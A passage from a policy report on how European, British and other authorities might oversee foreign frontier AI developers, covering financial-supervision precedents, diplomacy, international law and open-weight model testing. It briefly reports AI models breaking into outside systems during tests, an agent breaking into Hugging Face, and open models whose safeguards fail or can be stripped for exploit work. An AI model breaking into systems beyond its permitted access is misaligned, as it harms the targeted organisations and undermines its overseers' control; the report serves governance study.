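European supervisors have recently applied similar methods to technology companies. DORA sets duties for banks and also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began with the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, assessed which suppliers were critical and gave those suppliers a chance to respond.

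In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) lists them: Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, Google Cloud, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, Microsoft, NTT DATA, Oracle, Orange, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. These first designations came just over five years after the Commission proposed the law in September 2020.

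Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. But Google also builds frontier models and sells them to businesses through its cloud company, so supervisors can already ask about the AI services that Google Cloud provides to banks. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the three authorities' joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)).

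The authorities must consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important the banks that use it are, whether they rely on it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. Indirect use counts, so a bank that reaches Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud adds to the case for designating Anthropic. The case is weaker if banks can switch to a rival model within days. A developer can also apply to be designated, and the authorities must answer within six months. It might do so to reassure banks that are nervous about buying from it.

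Under EU rules, once the authorities have designated a supplier from outside the EU, financial firms may use it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. This gives the overseer a company within the EU to question. The overseer may inspect sites abroad only if the inspection is necessary and directly concerns services to EU financial firms, the company consents, and the foreign authority does not object. If an inspection is impossible, the overseer works from the documents it has and can take the gaps into account in its recommendations.

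ESMA can rely on the consent that LCH gave in advance, whereas a technology supplier can wait until the inspectors ask and then refuse.

The fines are also modest. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an investigation can owe up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. Over 182 days that comes to:

1% × 182 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.5% of a year's turnover

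The maximum under the AI Act is six times as high. DORA sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to accept it or explain why not, and the overseer can publicise a poor explanation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their contracts with the supplier. As with the Chinese auditors, the strongest pressure comes through customers that the regulator already controls.

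Some risk managers doubted from the start that the list would give European authorities much control over American cloud companies, according to Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026). The suppliers pay for the oversight through fees. The larger risk is that foreign companies stop serving European banks. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* says the Commission has to examine this risk when it reviews the subsidiary rule.

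### Britain's critical third parties

In 2023 Britain's Parliament created a regime to oversee "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators began overseeing the first four, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, on 13 July 2026. All four are also on the EU's longer list.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three supervisory authorities | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice |
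| Suppliers designated so far | 19 | 4 |
| Main tool | Recommendations, with pressure through banks | Rules that bind the supplier directly |
| Local subsidiary | Required | Not required |

The Treasury designated legal entities of Amazon, Google and Microsoft that are based in Luxembourg and Ireland, so Britain now has formal authority over companies abroad. To inspect an office there, it would still need the cooperation of the company or the local authorities. In January the British and EU regulators signed a memorandum on sharing information and coordinating their work.

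In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. When the Treasury chose only cloud companies, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said there might come a time to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The Treasury expects to designate more companies but wants to keep the number small.

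Designating an AI developer would only partly address dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* states that the oversight covers only the important services that a company provides to the financial sector. The EU authorities likewise look mainly at whether those services are secure and reliable. Regulators could ask Anthropic what happens to a bank if Claude stops working, and press it to protect its data centres, which would also help to prevent theft of a model. Neither regime was designed to stop a criminal with an ordinary account from using a model against a bank.

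### What carries over to an AI developer

Financial regulators succeeded most when the foreign firm needed their market, when they could manage without the firm, and when its home government agreed or did not object. The table applies these conditions to the precedents and to a developer that sells frontier models in Europe.

| Firms | Do they need the market? | Can the regulator bear their exit? | Does the home government agree? |
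|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese auditors | Their clients did | Yes, with losses for American shareholders | Only after the threat of delisting |
| London clearing houses | Yes, for their European business | Not yet | Yes, the Bank of England cooperates |
| SWIFT | Yes, its owners are banks | No, it had no comparable rival | Yes, Belgium leads the oversight |
| International banks after BCCI | Yes, for local business | Usually, since other banks can take over | Yes, as a condition of entry |
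| Critical technology suppliers | Yes | Only slowly for the largest cloud companies | It can block inspections at home |
| American AI developer | Probably, for a market as large as the EU | Yes, while comparable rivals remain | Doubtful for access to new models |

A regulator's leverage over a foreign developer is limited by how much its market is worth to that developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer makes €600 million a year in profit in Europe, and that opening its test records to European inspectors would cost it €50 million. It would open the records. But if its own government threatened to cancel contracts worth €1 billion a year in profit if it did, the developer would do better to leave Europe. Raising the European fine would not change this, because a company that has left has no more European profit to lose. A small country acting alone has little influence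 because its market is worth less. Several countries that make the same demand together put more profit at risk, and they save the developer work if they accept one set of answers, as the central banks do with SWIFT.

In the clearing dispute, the EU passed its law after its banks had come to depend on London. AI regulators could still act before banks become that dependent on a foreign model. If a bank uses one developer's model to search its code, answer customers and detect fraud, a supervisor will hesitate to make the bank stop using it. Supervisors could require large banks to keep a second model in regular use, as the EU now does with clearing accounts. The second model should come from a developer in a different country, so that one export order could not cut off both. Using it regularly would show the bank which tasks the second model could not do.

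**The home government.** The Chinese case is the most encouraging here because Beijing had also claimed that the audit papers were a matter of national security, yet it gave way once refusal threatened its companies' access to American capital. Europe would find it harder to put that kind of pressure on Washington. The White House has already asked developers to hold new models back from British testers, and it can answer European penalties with tariffs or export controls. China could retaliate too, but its companies had few other places to raise as much money.

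If a home government agrees to inspections, the PCAOB's conditions would work well for AI. An AI regulator should choose which model versions and tests to examine, see the unredacted results, and question the people who ran the tests. A developer that selects the evidence itself can satisfy a regulator while revealing little. The two governments might also agree to hold inspections at a secure site outside the regulator's offices, as the American and Chinese authorities did in Hong Kong.

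Speed is a bigger problem. Inspectors can still use an auditor's 2021 papers two years later, but AI models change much faster. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than five months after announcing Mythos Preview. At that pace, even the two years that American inspectors needed after Congress acted would span several generations of models. A regulator therefore needs its rights in place before a dangerous model appears. It could require developers to consent in writing to inspections when they first enter the market, as the EU does with clearing houses.

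### If the developer does not sell the model abroad

These powers mostly don't work on a model that its developer keeps in its home country, because there is no listing to end and no recognition to withdraw. Inspection rights also cover only business connected to the regulator's market. The PCAOB can read a Chinese audit firm's papers on a company listed in New York, but not its papers on a company listed only in Shanghai.

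A developer that sells some models abroad and keeps others in-house is easier for foreign regulators to reach. After BCCI collapsed, host countries began to look beyond a bank's local branch, because losses hidden elsewhere in the group could bring down the branch too. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to let a developer sell its ordinary models unless some capable authority, at home or abroad, checks the dangerous ones it does not sell. The argument is strongest where the models it sells and those it keeps in-house have much in common, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do, or where an in-house model has already broken into outside systems during tests. The regulator would need a law that clearly gives it this power, and it would have to be willing to lose access to the models on sale.

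A regulator could try to persuade a developer that sells nothing in its country, but it would lack the influence that central banks have over SWIFT's owners. It would have more power if the developer kept something valuable in the country. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records of international payments from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia, although SWIFT is a Belgian company. A country that hosts the data centre where a developer trains or runs an in-house model could make similar demands, but it might be able to do so only once. After the press revealed the American programme in 2006, SWIFT opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States.

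## What can governments obtain through diplomacy and international law?

A country whose market is too small to give it bargaining power can still ask the developer's home government, through diplomats, for access to a model, a warning about what that government has found, or a promise about the next model. In 2026 several governments obtained access and at least one received an early warning, but no government has announced a binding promise.

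### Talks with Washington

Governments have gained most by negotiating with the United States individually. Japan got a date for access from the US Treasury, India got an assurance about future cutoffs, and Britain regained its pre-release testing. Washington could reverse all of these concessions. When Washington lifted the June export controls, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

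A European Union delegation was in the United States at the time to settle what a technology dialogue would cover, how often officials would meet and at what level. The agenda was expected to include frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in advance that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". This position protects the AI Act but withholds the concession that the Trump administration probably wants most.

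A week earlier, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, while the White House was still restricting their access to models. They could have asked for access in return for joining, though it is unclear whether they did.

Governments may do better by appealing to American interests than by complaining about fairness. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, points out that American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so a weakness in a Japanese power company is also a problem for the US military. He adds that allies will not adopt American models that Washington can restrict without warning. A country with no American base and few customers for American AI has a weaker case.

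Threatening to buy AI models elsewhere gives governments limited leverage. Anton Leicht, who is sceptical about foreign regulation of AI developers, told Axios in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. But he thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

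### What groups of governments have produced

Two days after the export order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said the cutoff was something that can happen "with overreliance on certain models". He reportedly repeated the warning to G7 leaders. Canada itself had received access to Mythos Preview only twelve days before he spoke.

The G7 also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. Members could reach only a political understanding, because the G7 cannot make law.

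In late June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned about AI-powered cyber threats. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote (Nichols, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*). They urged organisations to get the basics of security right and give their security chiefs more authority, but imposed no duties. The American agencies signed the warning while their government was still withholding Mythos 5 from the other four countries.

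Financial bodies have more practice at turning shared advice into rules. The Financial Stability Board, which arranged to hear from Anthropic about weaknesses in the financial system, finished a common format for reporting cyber incidents in 2025. If supervisors adopt it, a bank attacked in several countries can use it to give each of them the same facts. After the BCCI scandal, the Basel Committee issued standards that countries put into national law without a treaty. Both bodies work through banks and their supervisors, and neither can give orders to AI developers.

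Government institutes that evaluate AI formed an international network in November 2024, with the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya among its ten founding members. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises. For the first exercise, they used Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. Membership gives an institute no right to test a restricted model. The White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute, even though both countries had helped found the network.

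The widest forum is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 together with a panel of 40 scientists. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member can take part, including countries that the G7 would not invite, but the dialogue covers only non-military AI and cannot impose obligations.

Chatham House wrote the week before that the meeting faced "an impossible balancing act". It argued that AI risks are shared, but that global governance cannot start without the United States and its AI companies, and the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals. It advised other countries to use the meeting to build regional cooperation and a shared body of evidence. This could be particularly useful to a government with no evaluation institute, which otherwise has to rely on what developers publish.

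Governments use all these channels mainly to share information. The most useful binding commitment is in the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, whose parties include the United States, Britain, Japan and most EU countries. It lets one state ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the first prepares a formal request for legal assistance. After an attack on a hospital, this could prevent the deletion of a developer's records of who had used its model. But the treaty can be used only when there is a crime to investigate, and China and Russia have not joined.

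### The encryption warning of December 2026

The clearest example of one government warning another about a discovery made with AI concerns cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods and exact timelines, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

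The warning had become public in stages. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the newer standards meant to replace today's methods. It had first shown the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. On 2 December, American agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum methods are designed to resist quantum computers and, according to the two companies, do not share the newly found weaknesses.

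At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's published attack or something else. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat while cryptocurrencies plunged.

Britain knew more about the discovery than most governments. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). On 3 December the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. He would not name the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA".

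Britain is the only foreign country publicly confirmed to have received a briefing. Canada, which belongs to the same intelligence alliance, may well have received one too. The French cyber agency, ANSSI, began its notice by referring to recent publications, which suggests it was responding at least partly to public information.

| Government | How it learned, as far as is public | What it did |
|---|---|---|
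| United States | From the developers | Urged its most sensitive networks to speed up |
| Britain | From the United States, through classified channels | Kept its deadline of 2030 for the highest-priority systems |
| Canada | Unknown | Kept deadlines of 2031 for high-priority systems and 2035 for the rest |
| France | Unknown | Saw no immediate operational threat; kept a 2030 target for sensitive systems |
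| Germany | Unknown | Did not rule out shorter deadlines |
| European Commission | Unknown | Said it shared the American concerns |

The French position comes from Le Monde Informatique's *IA et cryptographie* (2026), and the German and EU positions come from Claessens's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (2026).

### What could the other governments do with the warning?

A warning about a software flaw is of little use unless it names the product. This warning was more useful because a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption algorithm cannot be patched. The algorithm has to be replaced, and replacements already exist, so a government that knew only that it should hurry could start work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) advises organisations to find out where they use encryption, ask suppliers about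 their plans and begin with critical services. It also recommends products whose algorithms can be changed by an update. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) likewise treats this ability as part of the move to new algorithms.

Without the algorithm's name, however, a bank cannot tell whether to start with the encryption that hides its messages or with the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine. In its guidance, the NSA listed several methods to remove, including some that websites use widely, but did not say that any was broken.

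Governments also need to know how much time they have. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Suppose a ministry's files must stay secret for ten years and it needs four years to replace its encryption. The last files it protects with the old method must stay secret until year 14. If attackers can break that method only in year 15, the files are safe. If a discovery brings the date forward to year 9, attackers can read the last files too early by:

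10 + 4 − 9 = 5 years

A ministry that hears of the discovery a year late, and finishes a year late, exposes another year's files, the last of them for six years. The public warning included no date for this calculation, and only someone who knows the details of the discovery can estimate one. Whitehouse expected the threat to stay out of criminals' reach and remain "the domain of national security". That is reassuring for bank customers but much less so for a foreign ministry, which worries most about attacks by intelligence agencies.

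The NSA, one of those agencies, could use an undisclosed weakness to read the messages of governments that have not yet changed their encryption. There is no public evidence that it delayed a warning for this reason, and it gave up some of that advantage by urging everyone to migrate. But other countries do not know when it learned of the discovery, so they have to trust that it did not delay.

Telling every government the details would have come close to publishing them. It would be better to name the algorithms only to a few trusted cyber agencies and, on the same day, tell all other governments how urgent the problem is and how to fix it. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reports that the companies had continued testing despite an earlier request to stop expanding their encryption research. The companies defend this by saying that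 early discovery gives defenders time to act, but the defenders who hear first get the most time.

### Does a state have a duty to prevent harm abroad?

A country that received no warning might argue that it had a right to one. In the oldest precedent, sulphur fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, crossed the border and damaged land in Washington State. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The injury had to be established by "clear and convincing evidence". The tribunal awarded damages and set rules for how the smelter had to operate.

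The International Court of Justice applied a similar idea in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

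The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out more detailed duties in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. A state should:

- require authorisation for an activity that risks significant harm abroad, and have the risk assessed first;
- notify the states likely to be affected, share the technical information, and give them up to six months to reply before it decides;
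- consult them about preventive measures;
- warn them without delay in an emergency.

The articles are not a treaty, but courts have accepted some of the duties as customary law, at least for environmental harm. The table applies the articles to an American model that is good at hacking but has not yet harmed anyone.

| Requirement | Application to the model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the state's territory or under its control | The developer trains and runs the model in the United States | Good |
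| High probability of significant harm, or low probability of disaster | Test results show ability, but not how often criminals will use it | Arguable |
| Harm through physical consequences | A failed water system might qualify; stolen data probably would not | Weak for most cyberattacks |
| Causal link to the activity | A criminal has to misuse the model | Disputed |
| Risk that the state knew of or could have foreseen | US officials discussed Mythos Preview's abilities with Anthropic | Good |

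The articles fit a biological danger better, since disease is a physical consequence, but a person would still have to make and release the pathogen. They also fit accidents during testing better than crimes, because when a model breaks into a foreign company during its developer's test, the test causes the harm directly, without a criminal's involvement. The known break-ins did too little physical damage to make a strong case, but a foreign government could use them to argue that future tests need an assessment.

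The six-month reply period is too long for AI, since it exceeds the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1. The articles also let a state withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith. The December announcement, which gave the remedy but not the algorithms, looks much like the kind of partial notice that this exception allows.

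### Can a state complain before any harm occurs?

International law treats a failure to prevent harm differently from a failure to follow the proper steps. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens. A country that fears an attack therefore cannot yet claim that the United States failed to prevent it.

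A government could complain about a missing assessment or notification before any harm occurs. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along a border river without first assessing the risk to Nicaragua. Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. A state can therefore win on risk alone, although the Court's only remedy for the missing assessment was to declare the breach.

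To use that precedent for AI, a state would have to show that a rule developed for rivers and pollution also covers AI models. The United States would resist that argument. In 2021 it told a UN group that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace, which would require states to take reasonable steps against harmful activity from their territory. Britain took a similar view. France, Germany and Japan accept such a duty, so they would be better placed to bring the claim.

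The UN also has norms written for computer systems. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Four bear on dangerous models:

- **Use of territory.** States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A mere risk of misuse does not meet this test.
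- **Requests for help.** States should respond when another state asks for help against an attack on its critical infrastructure. This could cover a request to close an attacker's account with a developer.
- **Vulnerabilities.** States should encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share information on remedies. This is the norm that best fits the December warning.
- **Malicious tools.** States should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques. Washington could cite this norm in defence of its export order, so it may help a foreign government that wants a model restricted but hurt one that wants access.

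Because the norms are voluntary, a state that ignores them owes no compensation. Diplomats can still quote them to a government that has endorsed them, which is easier than persuading it to accept something new.

### Proof, attribution and enforcement

A victim would have trouble proving that an attacker had used a particular model, because the developer holds the records. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court accepted that a victim often cannot investigate on another state's territory and so may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, although that evidence must leave no reasonable doubt. But the Court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without its consent, partly to collect evidence. So a government could not expect approval for hacking a laboratory to find out what its model can do.

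A claim about notification needs less proof. Under the Commission's articles, a state that has reasonable grounds to expect a risk can send a documented explanation and ask for an assessment. Published test results would supply those grounds for a model like Mythos Preview, but a state may have nothing to document if the model is secret.

The United States would rightly say that criminals and private companies do not act on its behalf, but this matters less than it seems because the duty concerns what the government itself failed to do. The Trail smelter was private too. It is harder to settle how much the government must do. It does not have to guarantee that nobody is harmed, and Washington could cite its testing programme and export controls as evidence of reasonable care, though those measures also show that it can control a developer when it wants to.

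Enforcement is the most serious weakness. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. The United States ended its general consent in the 1980s, and China does not give it. Both can veto action by the UN Security Council. A state that wins its case may still wait a long time for compensation. Albania did not settle the compensation it owed Britain in the *Corfu Channel* case until the 1990s.

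Countries can avoid the problem of consent if a majority in the General Assembly votes to ask the Court for an advisory opinion. In July 2025 the Court advised that states must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating companies. A favourable opinion on AI would not be binding, but it would make it harder for a government to deny that any duty exists. The process would take years, and the opinion might be unfavourable.

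A formal letter is cheaper and faster. In it, a foreign government can tell the US government which capability worries it, cite the evidence, and ask for an assessment and an emergency contact. If harm follows, the US government cannot easily say it did not know of the danger. Several countries could send the same letter, which would also show that they agree on what they want.

### Does cooperation have to wait for a disaster?

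Governments may not make binding commitments about AI until a disaster frightens them. Chatham House makes the weaker claim that "Global disruption generates new coalitions", and it wants countries to prepare for a shared crisis. It thinks that restricting allies' access to models makes such a crisis more dangerous, because it leaves governments with less of the evidence and trust they would need to manage it.

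The Chernobyl disaster strongly supports the idea that a crisis helps governments reach agreement. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until instruments in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the explosion. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. But the treaty covered only warnings about accidents, and governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994.

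The events of 2026 fit the argument less well. Washington cut off its allies' access because of the security scare in June, and the countries that got access earlier that month had negotiated it without any disaster. Britain also received its December warning before anyone had been harmed. A crisis can divide governments as easily as it unites them, especially if each thinks it needs the same model for its own defence. Governments can clearly make small, confidential arrangements before a disaster, but there is little evidence yet that they can agree on wider, binding ones.

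Waiting for a disaster to prompt a treaty would also be dangerous, because attackers with a leaked model could keep producing new exploits while diplomats negotiated. The countries that want an agreement should therefore write a short one now, even if Washington will not sign it yet. It could require a home government to give notice within a day when a model escapes a test or is stolen, and within a set period when a developer finds a weakness that many countries share. It would need to name one office in each country to receive the notice and specify what that office may pass on to hospitals and banks.

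## What remains if the developer or its government refuses to cooperate?

Without anyone's consent, a foreign government can test and use models that anyone may download, develop its own, or use trade to penalize refusal. Downloading models is by far the cheapest option, and governments already do it.

### Testing a model without asking

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, could then test the model without negotiating for access. Its staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026).

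They found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In a test of writing exploits for part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who runs their own copy can remove its remaining refusals.

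A German or Kenyan institute could run the same tests if it had the engineers and the computing power, but it could not control who else uses the model. The United States is also a foreign regulator when the models are Chinese. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It recommended identifying which models are in use, strengthening defences and building an American alternative. The EU wants to take much the same steps in response to American models.

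A regulator has its best chance to influence an open model just before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it in between and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

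| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. For four more days, a concerned government could still have asked Moonshot or the Chinese government to withhold the weights.

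### What the DeepSeek restrictions achieved

Several governments restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025, mainly because it sent users' data to China.

| Country | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | The app disappeared from Italian app stores |
| Australia | The government banned it from official devices | Officials could no longer use it for work on those devices |
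| South Korea | The privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in February | DeepSeek changed its privacy terms, and downloads resumed in April |

DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. But it cooperated in South Korea, probably because it wanted to keep its users there. The Korean measure therefore worked as a condition of market access and improved privacy within about ten weeks.

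None of these measures applied to the weights. An Italian company could still run DeepSeek's model on its own servers, which would keep the data in Italy. A criminal could too, and no regulator can find every copy. A regulator could make large-scale misuse somewhat harder by requiring cloud companies to check their customers and report signs of an attack, because the biggest open models need expensive chips that few criminals own. That would not stop an attacker who rents servers in another country.

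### How much time do defenders have?

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May, while CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had contradicted estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead, but the joint test a week later still showed a large gap in hacking. The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts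 it at up to nine months and cites American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

If open models are six to seven months behind Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April, everyone will have a comparable open model in October or November 2026. But Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open models follow that trend at the same distance, they will take 13 or 14 months to match Mythos, until May or June 2027. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the recent jump.

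AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders who have the best closed models. Defenders who get access late have less of it. ENISA had only just started testing a Mythos model by 10 September, which left it four to eight weeks on the shorter estimate.

For some attacks, there is no time left to prepare. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in Firefox's source code but had not yet reached users. Software makers can help by shortening that delay, regardless of how the gap between open and closed models changes.

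The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access gives only a short delay, and that governments should spend their money and attention on repairs instead. That is a fair criticism of the US government, which has to choose between the two. A foreign regulator did not impose the restrictions and pays nothing to enforce them, so it does not face that choice. It benefits from the delay if hospitals and banks use the time to make repairs.

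Open models can help them do so. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence when OpenAI's agent broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A hospital should still keep such a model on an isolated machine, because the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

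### China as a foreign regulator

Beijing cannot use access to the Chinese market to influence American AI developers, because they have almost no Chinese sales to lose. Chinese institutions have gone without American frontier models for longer than anyone else. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. China also keeps foreign models out, under 2023 rules that let its internet regulator have a foreign AI service blocked if the service breaks Chinese law.

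China has responded mainly by building substitutes. DW reports that Chinese companies, facing American limits on advanced chips, concentrated on open models built with "good enough" technology. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a state-funded strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. The committee also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If so, China still depends partly on continued access to the models it is trying to replace.

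Beijing may also learn of some software flaws that American models find, because its two-day reporting rule applies even if a software maker heard of the flaw from Anthropic. It is unclear whether Chinese agencies did anything specifically about Mythos.

Few countries could copy this approach, because it took a large home market, many engineers and years of state support. It also puts China at risk, since a criminal can use Z.ai's published weights against a Chinese hospital as easily as against an American one.

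### Europe's own testers and models

The European Commission will invite bids to set up the EU's planned evaluation capacity, which is due in 2027 and must be able to test AI models' cyber skills. It will give the AI Office a European outside evaluator to choose, since most leading ones are based elsewhere. Some developers may also hire it, because those that follow the Code of Practice need outside evaluations.

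If a developer refuses to cooperate, the new evaluators will be able to test only open-weight models and whatever versions of its models they can buy. This testing would still be useful, because they could tell hospitals when an open model reaches the level of Mythos Preview without depending on Washington or London.

The Commission also wants European models. It has given computing time to a consortium called EUROPA, which is to build an open-source frontier model that works in all 24 official EU languages. Three research projects on AI for cyber defence start at the end of 2026. In its plan, the Commission mentions €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity and €100 million for defence technology start-ups, but accepts that frontier models will need "hundreds of billions" of euros, much of it private.

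The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* converts the two smaller sums to about $342 million and compares them with the $125 billion that Meta expects to invest this year. Meta spends that much in a day:

$125 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $342 million

That money could not pay for a European equivalent of Mythos, but it could pay for a specialised tool, perhaps based on an existing open model, that finds flaws in hospital software.

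### Banks look for other suppliers

The American export order of June and rising costs pushed foreign banks to look for additional AI suppliers, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. Some European regulators have reportedly raised concerns in private about relying on too few companies.

A second American supplier protects a bank against an outage or a price rise, but not against another export order. A bank that switches to Mistral may still run its model on an American cloud. According to The Record, European companies have about 15% of the European cloud market, down from 29% in 2017, and three foreign companies have more than 70%.

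An open model on the bank's own computers is the most secure back-up, because nobody can withdraw it. It will usually be weaker, and the bank needs staff to run it. These drawbacks may be acceptable when the bank is searching its own code for flaws. Many criminals will use the same open models, so the bank would at least find the flaws that those criminals are likely to find.

### Leicht's case against technological sovereignty

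Anton Leicht doubts that foreign laws can constrain American developers, but he also thinks most countries should not try to build frontier models. In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that they are too far behind in money, energy, chips and talent, and that the frontier is moving too fast for them to catch up. A weaker national model may do more harm than having none, because ministers who have funded it will keep hoping it succeeds and may push companies and civil servants to use it instead of something better.

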